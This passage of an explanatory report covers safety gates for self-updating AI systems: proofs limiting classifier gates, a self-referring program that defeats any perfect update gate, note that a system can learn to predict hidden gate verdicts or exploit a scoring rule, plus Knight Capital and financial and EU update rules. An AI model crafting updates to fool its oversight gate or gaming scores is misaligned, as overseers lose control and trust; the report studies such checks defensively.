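For example, suppose the gate uses a single score that follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe updates, with averages one standard deviation apart. With $\alpha=3$, the inequality becomes $t_n\le 2.72\,\delta_n^{2/3}$, so cutting the false acceptance rate $\delta_n$ by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper limit on the true acceptance rate $t_n$ by a factor of 100. If $\delta_n=0.1/n^2$, the total risk is about 0.16 and the true acceptance rates add up to at most 2.1, so the gate would accept at most about two safe updates on average, however long it ran.

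Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality in step 3 is standard, but applying it to a series of updates is new. Combining several classifiers or retraining the gate doesn't avoid the inequality, because the result at each step is still a rule that accepts some measurements and rejects others.

### A million updates

No real system receives infinitely many updates, so the calculation for a fixed number is more useful. With bell-shaped scores, the best possible gate has the true acceptance rate

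$$t(\delta)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\Delta\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the separation $\Delta$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The best strategy is to spread the risk budget evenly.

Dividing a budget of 1 equally among a million updates gives each a false acceptance rate of one in a million. The gate's threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe update. At a separation of 1, this is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe update, and only 0.0087% of safe updates score that high. The gate therefore accepts about 87 of every million safe updates.

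This figure assumes that all the proposals are safe. If only half are, the gate accepts about 44. The budget is also fairly loose. If all the proposals were unsafe, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through.

The result depends enormously on the separation, as the same formula shows:

| Separation | Chance that a safe update outscores an unsafe one | Safe updates accepted out of a million |
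|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 87 |
| 2 | 92% | about 2,950 |
| 3 | 98% | about 39,800 |
| 4 | 99.8% | about 226,000 |

A separation of 1 describes a poor test. Scrivens measured lower values, between 0.06 and 0.09, on three simulated robots, but those gates assessed random changes from the controller's weights. A gate that tests behaviour could do much better. A payment company that retrains its fraud model weekly for ten years makes about 520 updates. With a budget of 1 for the whole period, it could accept about 15 safe updates at a separation of 1 and about 280 at a separation of 3. Improving the test would help the company far more than dividing the budget more cleverly.

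The theorem doesn't cover false acceptance rates that have a finite total but fall more slowly than any power law with a finite total, such as $\delta_n=1/(n\ln^2 n)$ from the second update on. Step 4 then fails, because $\sum\delta_n^{\beta}$ is infinite. Scrivens accepts that the best classifier can sometimes meet both conditions here, and with the bell curves above it does. Since whoever runs the gate chooses the schedule, the theorem doesn't rule out classifier gates in general. But a slow schedule helps very little in practice, because the maximum of 87 applies to every way of dividing a budget of 1 among a million updates at a separation of 1.

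### Gates that require a proof

Scrivens recommends a *verifier*, a gate that accepts an update only when it has a proof that a stated property holds. The certified weight ranges of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work on this principle with a box. Scrivens uses a ball around the current weights $\theta_0$. Its radius depends on the safety margin $m$, which is how far the current system is from breaking the requirement, and on the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the most that the relevant behaviour can change per unit of movement in the weights. The gate accepts new weights $\theta$ if

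$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert<r=\frac{m}{L}.$$

Within that distance, the behaviour changes by less than the margin. One simulated robot controller with 240 weights stayed at least 0.326 units from every obstacle. Dividing that margin by the estimated constant, 44.57, gives a radius of 0.0073. Scrivens tried 200 random changes within this radius, and all were safe.

Like a classifier, the ball gate accepts some weights and rejects others. The theorem does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe updates, and the theorem assumes that no such region exists in the measurements the gate uses. The gate's advantage therefore comes from knowing a safe region. Scrivens notes that a classifier might also succeed if the system could only propose changes inside a region that somebody had already verified.

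Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, using an add-on with 147,456 trainable weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its level after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 outside it. Scrivens reports that the gate accepted 35.2% of safe updates and no unsafe ones.

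That percentage is less informative than it looks because it depends on how many changes Scrivens sampled inside and outside the ball. Of the 142 safe changes tested, 50 were inside. The radius didn't come from the proof, because Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the weight vector. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated constant of 0.168 would have given a radius of about 97. Inside the smaller ball, perplexity rose by at most 0.05.

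The guarantee also rests on an estimate. Scrivens measured the constant in 100 random directions and multiplied it by five for safety, but the true value could still be higher in a direction that wasn't tested. Scrivens could prove the constants for smaller networks, with up to 17,408 weights. For a network of GPT-2's size, the paper's theoretical bounds allow only about 3.5 training steps.

### The companion experiments

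*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifier gates on changes to the robot controller, and all of them failed the two conditions. One, a deep network, had classified all its training examples correctly, yet its false acceptance rates added up to more than 50. Most of the gates ran at their ordinary thresholds, though, and any gate with a constant error rate fails by definition. The experiment shows that these gates made many mistakes, but it did not test how well they would do if someone tightened them over time.

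A system that keeps learning soon outgrows a single ball, so Scrivens runs the full safety test again when the system nears the edge and draws a new ball around the new weights. With ten successive balls, a simulated robot arm improved steadily and the gate accepted no unsafe changes. After Scrivens added obstacles, the gate accepted no unsafe changes in four of five runs, but accepted 6 in 400 checks in the other run. This could not have happened with a valid constant, so the estimated constant must have been too low.

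The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Of 200 fine-tuning steps, 158 (79%) stayed inside the current ball. Each of the other 42 triggered a safety test with ten harmful prompts, and the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts per test, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and finished the run unsafe, with a score of 0.98.

The ten-prompt run doesn't support Scrivens's conclusion that the guarantee holds whichever test defines safety. The radius in that run came from a margin of 1.0, but a score of 0.98 counts as unsafe, so the real margin appears to have been at most 0.02. A radius based on that margin would be at least fifty times smaller.

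Like a certified box, the proof covers only the stated property, the chosen test cases and changes to the weights, even if its constant is correct. For example, a model can keep its perplexity low and still stop refusing harmful requests. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns that freezing a coding agent's weights is not enough, because the range of changes it can reach through its prompts, tools and code may keep growing.

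### An update that is good only if the gate rejects it

Scrivens's limits come from imperfect measurements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence derive another limit from logic. It would apply even to a gate that could read every line of an update's code.

They treat an AI system as a program, and give it a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The gate must always reach a decision, must never accept a program that isn't better, and must never reject one that is. Now suppose that somebody proposes a program that works like this:

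- It runs the gate on itself.
- If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this program, it has accepted something no better than the current one, and if it rejects the program, it has turned down an improvement. The program can refer to its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. The same construction also makes a gate fail when it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Moser and colleagues provide computer-checkable versions of these proofs.

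Adding randomness to the gate doesn't avoid this limit. Suppose a gate uses coin tosses and gives the right answer on every update with probability at least two thirds. Since the gate always finishes, another program could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a perfect non-random gate, which the proof has already ruled out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to construct an update that the gate misjudges, but such an update still exists, and a system that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

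The theorem excludes only a gate that is right about every possible program. A gate can still avoid accepting any bad update by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any good one by accepting everything. A gate that requires a proof of improvement falls between these extremes. One example is the Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Such a gate never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, derives related limits on certifying that a safety property survives self-modification.

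The theorem doesn't apply to decisions that involve a person, because a person isn't a program in the theorem's sense, but human reviewers may still be unreliable.

### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

Practical gates run tests with a time limit, so the self-referring program fails. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed number of steps. The whole gate then takes longer than any single proposal is allowed to run, so a program that runs the gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0. Moser and colleagues prove that, under these limits, a gate can find an improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, and never accepts anything else.

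But "improvement" now means a higher score within the time limit. Suppose a system can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to meet the limit, so its measured score is 0. An update makes it fast on one task and unable to solve another. The update meets the gate's standard because the measured score rises to 1, but the number of tasks the system can solve at any speed falls to 9. After five such updates, the measured score is 5, and the system can solve only 5 tasks at any speed.

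The loss in this example was outside what the test could measure. Nobody cheated, and the system did not try to predict the gate. The same was true of the simulated fraud model, whose totals did not change while it treated one group of customers worse. Moser and colleagues recommend a quick test for each update and an occasional longer one. The longer test would reveal the missing tasks, but how often to run it is an open question when the system can adapt to the schedule.

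### How far the limits apply to real updates

Scrivens's conditions suit irreversible harm, where even one false acceptance may be too many. They are stricter than necessary for a fraud model if its operator can restore last week's version. For such a system, average loss over time, as in Feng's method with abstention, is a more sensible measure than the total number of mistakes.

Real updates also differ from the random changes in Scrivens's experiments. Engineers and training algorithms choose updates to improve a score, which can make a bad update look better than a bad random change would. Few updates today contain a copy of the gate that judges them, but Composer's broken commands show that a system can learn to exploit a scoring rule without reading the rule's code.

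Where the limits do apply, making fewer updates greatly raises the share of safe updates that can be accepted. With a risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the best classifier accepts 0.0087% of safe updates in a series of a million, about 9% in a series of 100 and 39% in a series of 10. But larger, rarer releases are harder to test, and the model gets worse between them.

The operator can instead narrow what an update may change. An update that stays inside a verified region needs no further test of the verified property, though the Split-MNIST results showed how little a model may learn there. Proofs work best for properties that are easy to state exactly, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle or a cap on a refund, and less well for fair treatment or good medical judgement, which nobody has defined exactly.

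Fresh evidence can do more. Scrivens's theorem assumes a fixed limit on how well the gate can tell safe updates from unsafe ones, but a gate that tests each update on more new cases can tell them apart better. For a comparison like Fibresolve's, with a 10-point margin, keeping the false acceptance rate to 5% takes about 36 patients with the disease. By the same approximate formula, keeping it to one in a million takes about 180. With 180 new patients with the disease for every update, the gate would still accept 80% of the versions that are as good as the old one.

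*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a similar gate. It replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test that is separate from the process that proposes updates, and it divides a fixed error allowance across the whole series of updates. If the tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement stays below a chosen level. This approach requires more testing and misses more improvements.

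The system that proposes updates must not control this evidence. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that prevents the system from editing the criteria for accepting its updates and rejects any update supported only by an old test set. In a trial of this gate, a small model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70%.

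## Financial firms: hard limits on orders and independent checks on models

A trading firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour, so regulators of automated trading require limits on the orders that a firm's software can send, rather than relying only on tests of each new version. For the models that banks use to detect fraud or estimate loan losses, regulators have mostly relied on review by people who did not build the model.

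### A check between the algorithm and the exchange

A broker with *market access* can send orders directly to an exchange, for itself or for clients who trade through its connection. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires these brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate another order.

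Suppose a broker allows an algorithm $1 million per order and $20 million in total. Retraining makes the algorithm more aggressive, and it tries to buy 28,000 shares at $50 each. The check blocks the whole $1.4 million order, whereas projection would trim it to the nearest permitted size. If the algorithm sends fourteen orders of $100,000 instead, each one passes the per-order limit, but they all count towards the $20 million total. The total has to include orders that the exchange has not yet filled. Otherwise a fast algorithm could send hundreds of orders before the first purchase registers.

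Like other limits on outputs, this one applies to every new version of the algorithm, because the check uses only the order, the market price and the firm's current position. This holds only if the check runs after the last program that can create or alter an order, and if no update changes the check.

Each broker, not the SEC, sets the dollar limits, which must be appropriate to the broker's business. The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), so a client whose algorithm keeps hitting a limit can't raise it. A broker may still hand certain regulatory checks to a client that is itself a broker, but only if that client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account, as National Law Review reports. A broker may also use another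 company's risk software if it keeps exclusive control and examines the software itself.

Brokers still make mistakes with these limits. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that left some order types out of their price controls, set unreasonable capital thresholds, or let an exchange choose the thresholds without their input. If a limit is far too high, it can work as designed and still never stop anything.

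### Testing and stopping in the EU

The EU regulates changes to trading algorithms as well as the orders they place. Its main technical rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016), known as RTS 6. An investment firm must test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits such as caps on the number of financial instruments it trades and the value of its orders.

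A firm whose algorithm retrains every night has to decide when small changes add up to a substantial update. If it never counts them as substantial, the algorithm could end up very different from the version the firm tested. The limits on orders matter most in that case, because they apply however the firm classifies the changes.

RTS 6 requires controls before an order goes out, real-time alerts for disorderly trading, and further controls after the trade. Under one of the pre-trade controls, a system must switch off after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Firms also need a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It can't reverse completed trades, so its value depends on how quickly somebody decides to use it.

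### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the market access rule began to apply, a faulty software deployment cost the company more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. None of the software was learning, but an update caused the loss, and the order limits Knight lacked would have worked the same way on a system that learns.

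Knight's order router split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight was to install the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

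When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because nothing stopped it when a parent order was complete. From 212 parent orders, the router generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

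Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring the previous version, often a good response to a bad update, failed here because that version contained the fault.

Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong place or couldn't stop an order:

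| Area | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous orders | Checks before orders reached the router | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Price | A cap 9.5% away from the best market price | Cover for orders placed before the market opened, including the 212 |
| Capital | A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | A link between that limit and an automatic stop |
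| Monitoring | A screen showing positions after each trade | Automatic alerts, and the limits themselves on the screen |
| Deployment | Written procedures in other groups | A written procedure and a second check for the router |
| Emergencies | A technology team | Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

A cap on order size would probably not have helped, because the 4 million trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 each, which is an ordinary size. Comparing the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

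An automatic limit on capital would also have stopped the router. Knight's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would then have lost about $7 million. This is a rough estimate, because the actual loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

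Knight had also received warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Earlier, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether the firm could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

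Knight's compliance reviews had a similar gap. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Harmful orders that pass every check

An algorithm can lose a lot of money without breaking a limit on order size or total position. Suppose it buys 1,000 shares at $50.02 and immediately sells them at $49.98. It loses $40 and returns to a position of zero. After 10,000 such trades it has lost $400,000, although it never held more than about $50,000 of shares. A separate limit on losses would catch this. Knight had an automatic shutdown of that kind for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

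Manipulation is harder to stop with a numerical limit. Researchers at the Wharton business school simulated AI trading programs that reacted to one another's trades. The programs could gradually arrive at manipulated prices without communicating, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*. Each order might be small and reasonably priced, so checking orders one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. Several firms' programs could also sell at once in response to the same signal, and the market could fall even if every firm stayed within its own limits.

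A limit on one firm therefore doesn't limit what several firms do together. An exchange or regulator that sees all their trades is better placed to detect joint behavior, though usually after the trades have happened.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater have so far not allowed AI to decide trades by itself, 凤凰网 reports. UK supervisors are preparing for that to change. The Bank of England wrote in response to a parliamentary inquiry that its AI Consortium, a forum of public and private experts, was studying what happens as firms adopt AI for uses that matter more for financial stability, including credit assessment and trading.

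### Independent review inside banks

A program can check an order's price and size, but not whether a borrower has a 3% chance of defaulting. If a bank's credit model estimates 3% and the true figure is 6%, the estimate still looks acceptable. The bank has to examine the model and compare its predictions for borrowers with how often they later default.

From 2011, US banks had their models independently checked under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance's central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning that people with enough knowledge, independence and influence should examine a model critically and be able to get it changed. Regulators expected banks to validate each model before use and review it at least once a year.

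On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance keeps effective challenge but is looser than the 2011 text. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, points out that the 2011 text had no such threshold. Banks now decide how often to validate a model based on its purpose, how often it changes and practical constraints. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

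That last point is partly sensible, since an independent department can still do poor work. But reporting lines matter when a reviewer wants to stop a profitable model. Under the guidance, reviewers should have enough independence and standing to bring about changes, and the bank decides how to arrange this.

The guidance also has little force. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The bank therefore mostly sets the limits on a model's use itself and provides the people who check it.

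A bank may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent. The agencies suggest that the bank then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank might let a new lending model approve only loans below $10,000 until the validators finish. This cap would reduce the damage from a bad estimate, much as an order limit does in trading, but it wouldn't improve the model's estimates.

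Checking a model in this way takes time. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) lists traditional validation methods and cautious risk departments among the reasons for slow AI deployment that came up at the Bank of England's discussions with firms in late 2025. A bank that takes three months to validate a model can't repeat that process for every weekly retraining.

### What applies to generative and agentic AI

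The new US guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI models such as a fraud model that scores each payment. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks. In a footnote, the agencies say they excluded these models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to determine the appropriate controls through its own risk management and governance.

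US banks can therefore use these systems without following any part of this guidance, though they must still obey the law and meet the general requirement to operate safely. A cautious bank could apply effective challenge to the systems anyway, but if another bank chose much lighter checks, an examiner would have no detailed federal standard for model validation to judge those checks by.

The guidance can cover only part of a process. Suppose a fraud model scores a payment, and an AI agent reads the score, looks at the customer's history and decides whether to block the card. The guidance covers the model but not the agent. A learned rule for choosing among agents, like the one in the Santander experiments, could plausibly be covered or not.

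The exclusion leaves the least specific guidance for systems whose behaviour can change through a new prompt, tool or memory, without anyone at the bank retraining a model. There is still a reasonable case for waiting, because much of the guidance concerns numerical estimates that a bank can compare with later outcomes. That approach suits a forecast of loan losses much better than an agent that answers emails and updates accounts. Detailed rules written in early 2026 might also have become outdated. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

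The definition of a model also excludes fixed, rule-based programs that don't rely on statistical, economic or financial theories. A program that blocks every order above $1 million would not count as a model, and Knight's router probably wouldn't have either. Banks need separate controls for changes to such software, because a mistake in it can remove the limit on everything else.

### Canada, the UK and models that recalibrate themselves

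Canada has taken a broader approach. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated institutions, including banks and insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so a bank can't exclude a generative system simply because the technology is new. As in the United States, the amount of checking depends on the risk a model poses.

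The UK's 2023 model risk principles apply whatever technology a model uses. The regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. A model that recalibrates itself by adjusting its parameters to new data therefore falls under the same principles as one that staff adjust by hand.

It is hard to decide when such a model has become a different one. If a parameter rises by 1% every week, no single change looks important, but after a year the parameter is 68% higher. As with bio-creep, the remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed reference, in this case the version the bank last validated.

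The US guidance treats recalibration mainly as something a bank might do when a model's performance slips. It mentions the frequency and scope of changes as reasons to adjust the timing of validation, but doesn't specify the point at which a recalibrated model needs a new validation. A bank could set that point itself, for example by requiring a new validation when any important parameter moves more than 10% from its validated value. A parameter that rose 1% a week would pass that limit in the tenth week. Because the limit applies only to parameters, it would miss a change in the data that makes the old values wrong.

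### When the model belongs to a supplier

A bank that rents a model can't easily apply such a rule, because the supplier may not reveal the parameters or announce every change. UK firms increasingly rely on outside suppliers for the AI systems that matter most to them. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a Bank of England survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

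According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. This makes it hard for banks to carry out the effective challenge that banking supervisors have asked for since 2011. A supplier can describe its own tests, but the bank also needs to know how the model performs on the bank's customers.

The new US guidance does address suppliers of the models it covers. Even if a bank does not receive the code, the training data or the method, it should validate the product, using its own staff or an outside party, and monitor the results. This is possible for a credit score, because the bank can compare scores with later defaults without looking inside the model. It is harder for a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of uses. In the UK, MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party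 suppliers in finance* (2026) summarizes the FCA's work with about 140 firms and calls it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' AI fits a firm's own risk framework.

Because firms depend on the same suppliers, one bad update could also affect many of them at once. Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the UK survey. Roundtable proposals to speed up adoption included minimum standards for third-party AI providers, so that banks would at least not each have to demand the same basic evidence.

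The survey relies on firms' descriptions of their own practices, and only 105 of the 196 firms that responded completed the full version. The regulators also warn against comparing years too closely, because the respondents and questions have changed.

### Can people catch the errors?

Most of these UK firms restrict their agents in some way. Of those that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. The survey found that 46% of firms used agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% used agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year.

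Supervisors have begun to doubt how much protection a human reviewer provides. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a "human in the loop".

Knight's case supports their doubts. Its router made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve. Senior staff saw the positions growing on the monitoring screen soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from, and the screen lagged behind the market. When people intervened, one of their actions made the fault worse.

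Slower decisions give a reviewer more time, but not necessarily better information. An employee who approves an agent's proposed payment may see only the agent's summary of the case. An employee who approves 200 payments a day, nearly all of them correct, can easily stop reading closely. A fixed ceiling on payments applies however closely the employee reads, but it doesn't stop fraudulent payments below the ceiling.

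Making a named person accountable has its own weaknesses. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) says that an October 2026 FCA paper found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring at financial firms. In the UK survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

Even clear accountability depends on what the accountable person knows. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a document saying only that the company had "processes" in place to comply, and the SEC found it defective for that reason. The chief executive had not noticed the error, and eight senior employees had already signed certifications in a report with a similar one. All nine believed that Knight was complying with the rule.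 Less than five months later, Knight had no automatic limit in place to stop its router.

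## The EU AI Act: when an update requires a new assessment

US bank supervisors let each bank decide when a recalibrated model needs a new validation. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules in law for when an updated AI system needs a new assessment. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The *provider* develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it at work.

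Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Like an FDA authorisation, the assessment covers one version of the system.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. An unplanned bug fix that does neither is not a substantial modification.

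Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer. The provider doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, cites the EU's general guide on product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect.

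The same paragraph, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires the documentation to describe in detail the planned changes to the system and its performance, and the technical measures that will keep it compliant.

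The Act's recitals help courts interpret the articles but can't override them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the initial assessment must also have covered the planned changes, so it isn't enough for the provider to state that it will retrain the model. The recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, which may not include a model that staff retrain by hand once a month. This matters little, because the general definition already excludes planned changes to any system.

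The article covers changes that affect compliance, while the recital covers changes that "may affect" it, and this difference could matter in practice. A provider that follows the article could test an unplanned update, find that the system still meets every requirement, and release it without a new assessment. Under the recital, a possible effect on compliance would be enough to require one.

### A hiring model retrained every month

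Suppose a vendor sells a retailer a model that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor plans to retrain it every month on the latest twelve months of applications, using the same kinds of information about each person. Each new version must agree with experienced recruiters on at least 80% of a fixed set of test applications, and its shortlisting rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points. These figures are invented, because the Act doesn't set any.

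The March version scores 83% with a gap of 3 points, so the vendor can release it without a new assessment. The April version is more accurate, at 84%, but its 7-point gap puts it outside the plan. Releasing it would probably be a substantial modification, because the wider gap is relevant to the Act's requirements about bias.

In June the retailer adds its existing staff's attendance records and performance reviews to the training data. The model might learn that long absences are associated with poor reviews, and then give lower scores to applicants who have been ill or taken parental leave. Both test figures could stay within their limits, since neither measures this effect. But the plan covered retraining only on the same kind of data as before, and the Act also sets requirements for the data, so the system very likely needs a new assessment.

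Because the retailer made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified system and is responsible for that assessment. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must help. Under the 2026 amendments to Article 25, this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change. The vendor might therefore keep sending monthly updates that it has tested without the new data.

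CERRE's paper, which uses a similar hiring tool as an example, also describes changes that are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Lowering the cut-off affects who gets an interview without changing any code or training data. The vendor might replace the language model inside the tool with a newer version, which could change the tool's accuracy considerably.

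Monthly retraining can also preserve a model's mistakes, even when every version passes. The retailer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, and it interviews only people the model has shortlisted. Each retraining replaces about a twelfth of the data, so after a year all the evidence about job performance comes from people the model selected. If the first version underrated applicants with gaps in their work history, the data for later versions will include very few such applicants whose work could reveal the mistake.

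Article 15 deals with such *feedback loops*. When providers design a system that continues to learn, they must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and they must take measures against any loops that remain. The retailer could, for example, interview a small random sample of the applicants the model rejected, much as the Santander rule kept trying agents it would not otherwise have chosen.

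### Who writes the plan and who checks it

Lawmakers set broad requirements, and the provider turns them into tests, pass marks and a list of planned changes. For a hiring tool, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment. According to a recital in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems such as face recognition are the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessors, known as *notified bodies*. Even for these systems, a provider that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards can choose to assess itself.

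Outside assessment is more common for regulated products. The law on each type of product determines whether a notified body takes part in the assessment, which also covers the AI requirements. A manufacturer may do the assessment itself only if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

The amendments set a different rule for certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body. The company therefore can't choose a lenient one, though it still pays the body that assesses it.

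In the hiring example, the vendor writes the plan, judges whether it meets the Act's requirements, tests each monthly version and decides whether the plan covers that version. National authorities can inspect the documentation and order corrections, but they have no routine role before an update goes out. The FDA doesn't review individual updates under a plan either, but it must approve the plan itself. The vendor sets its own pass marks, so they are an external limit only in that they must meet the Act's requirements.

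### The rules for high-risk systems start later

None of these duties applies to the hiring tool yet. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the delayed uses. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4).

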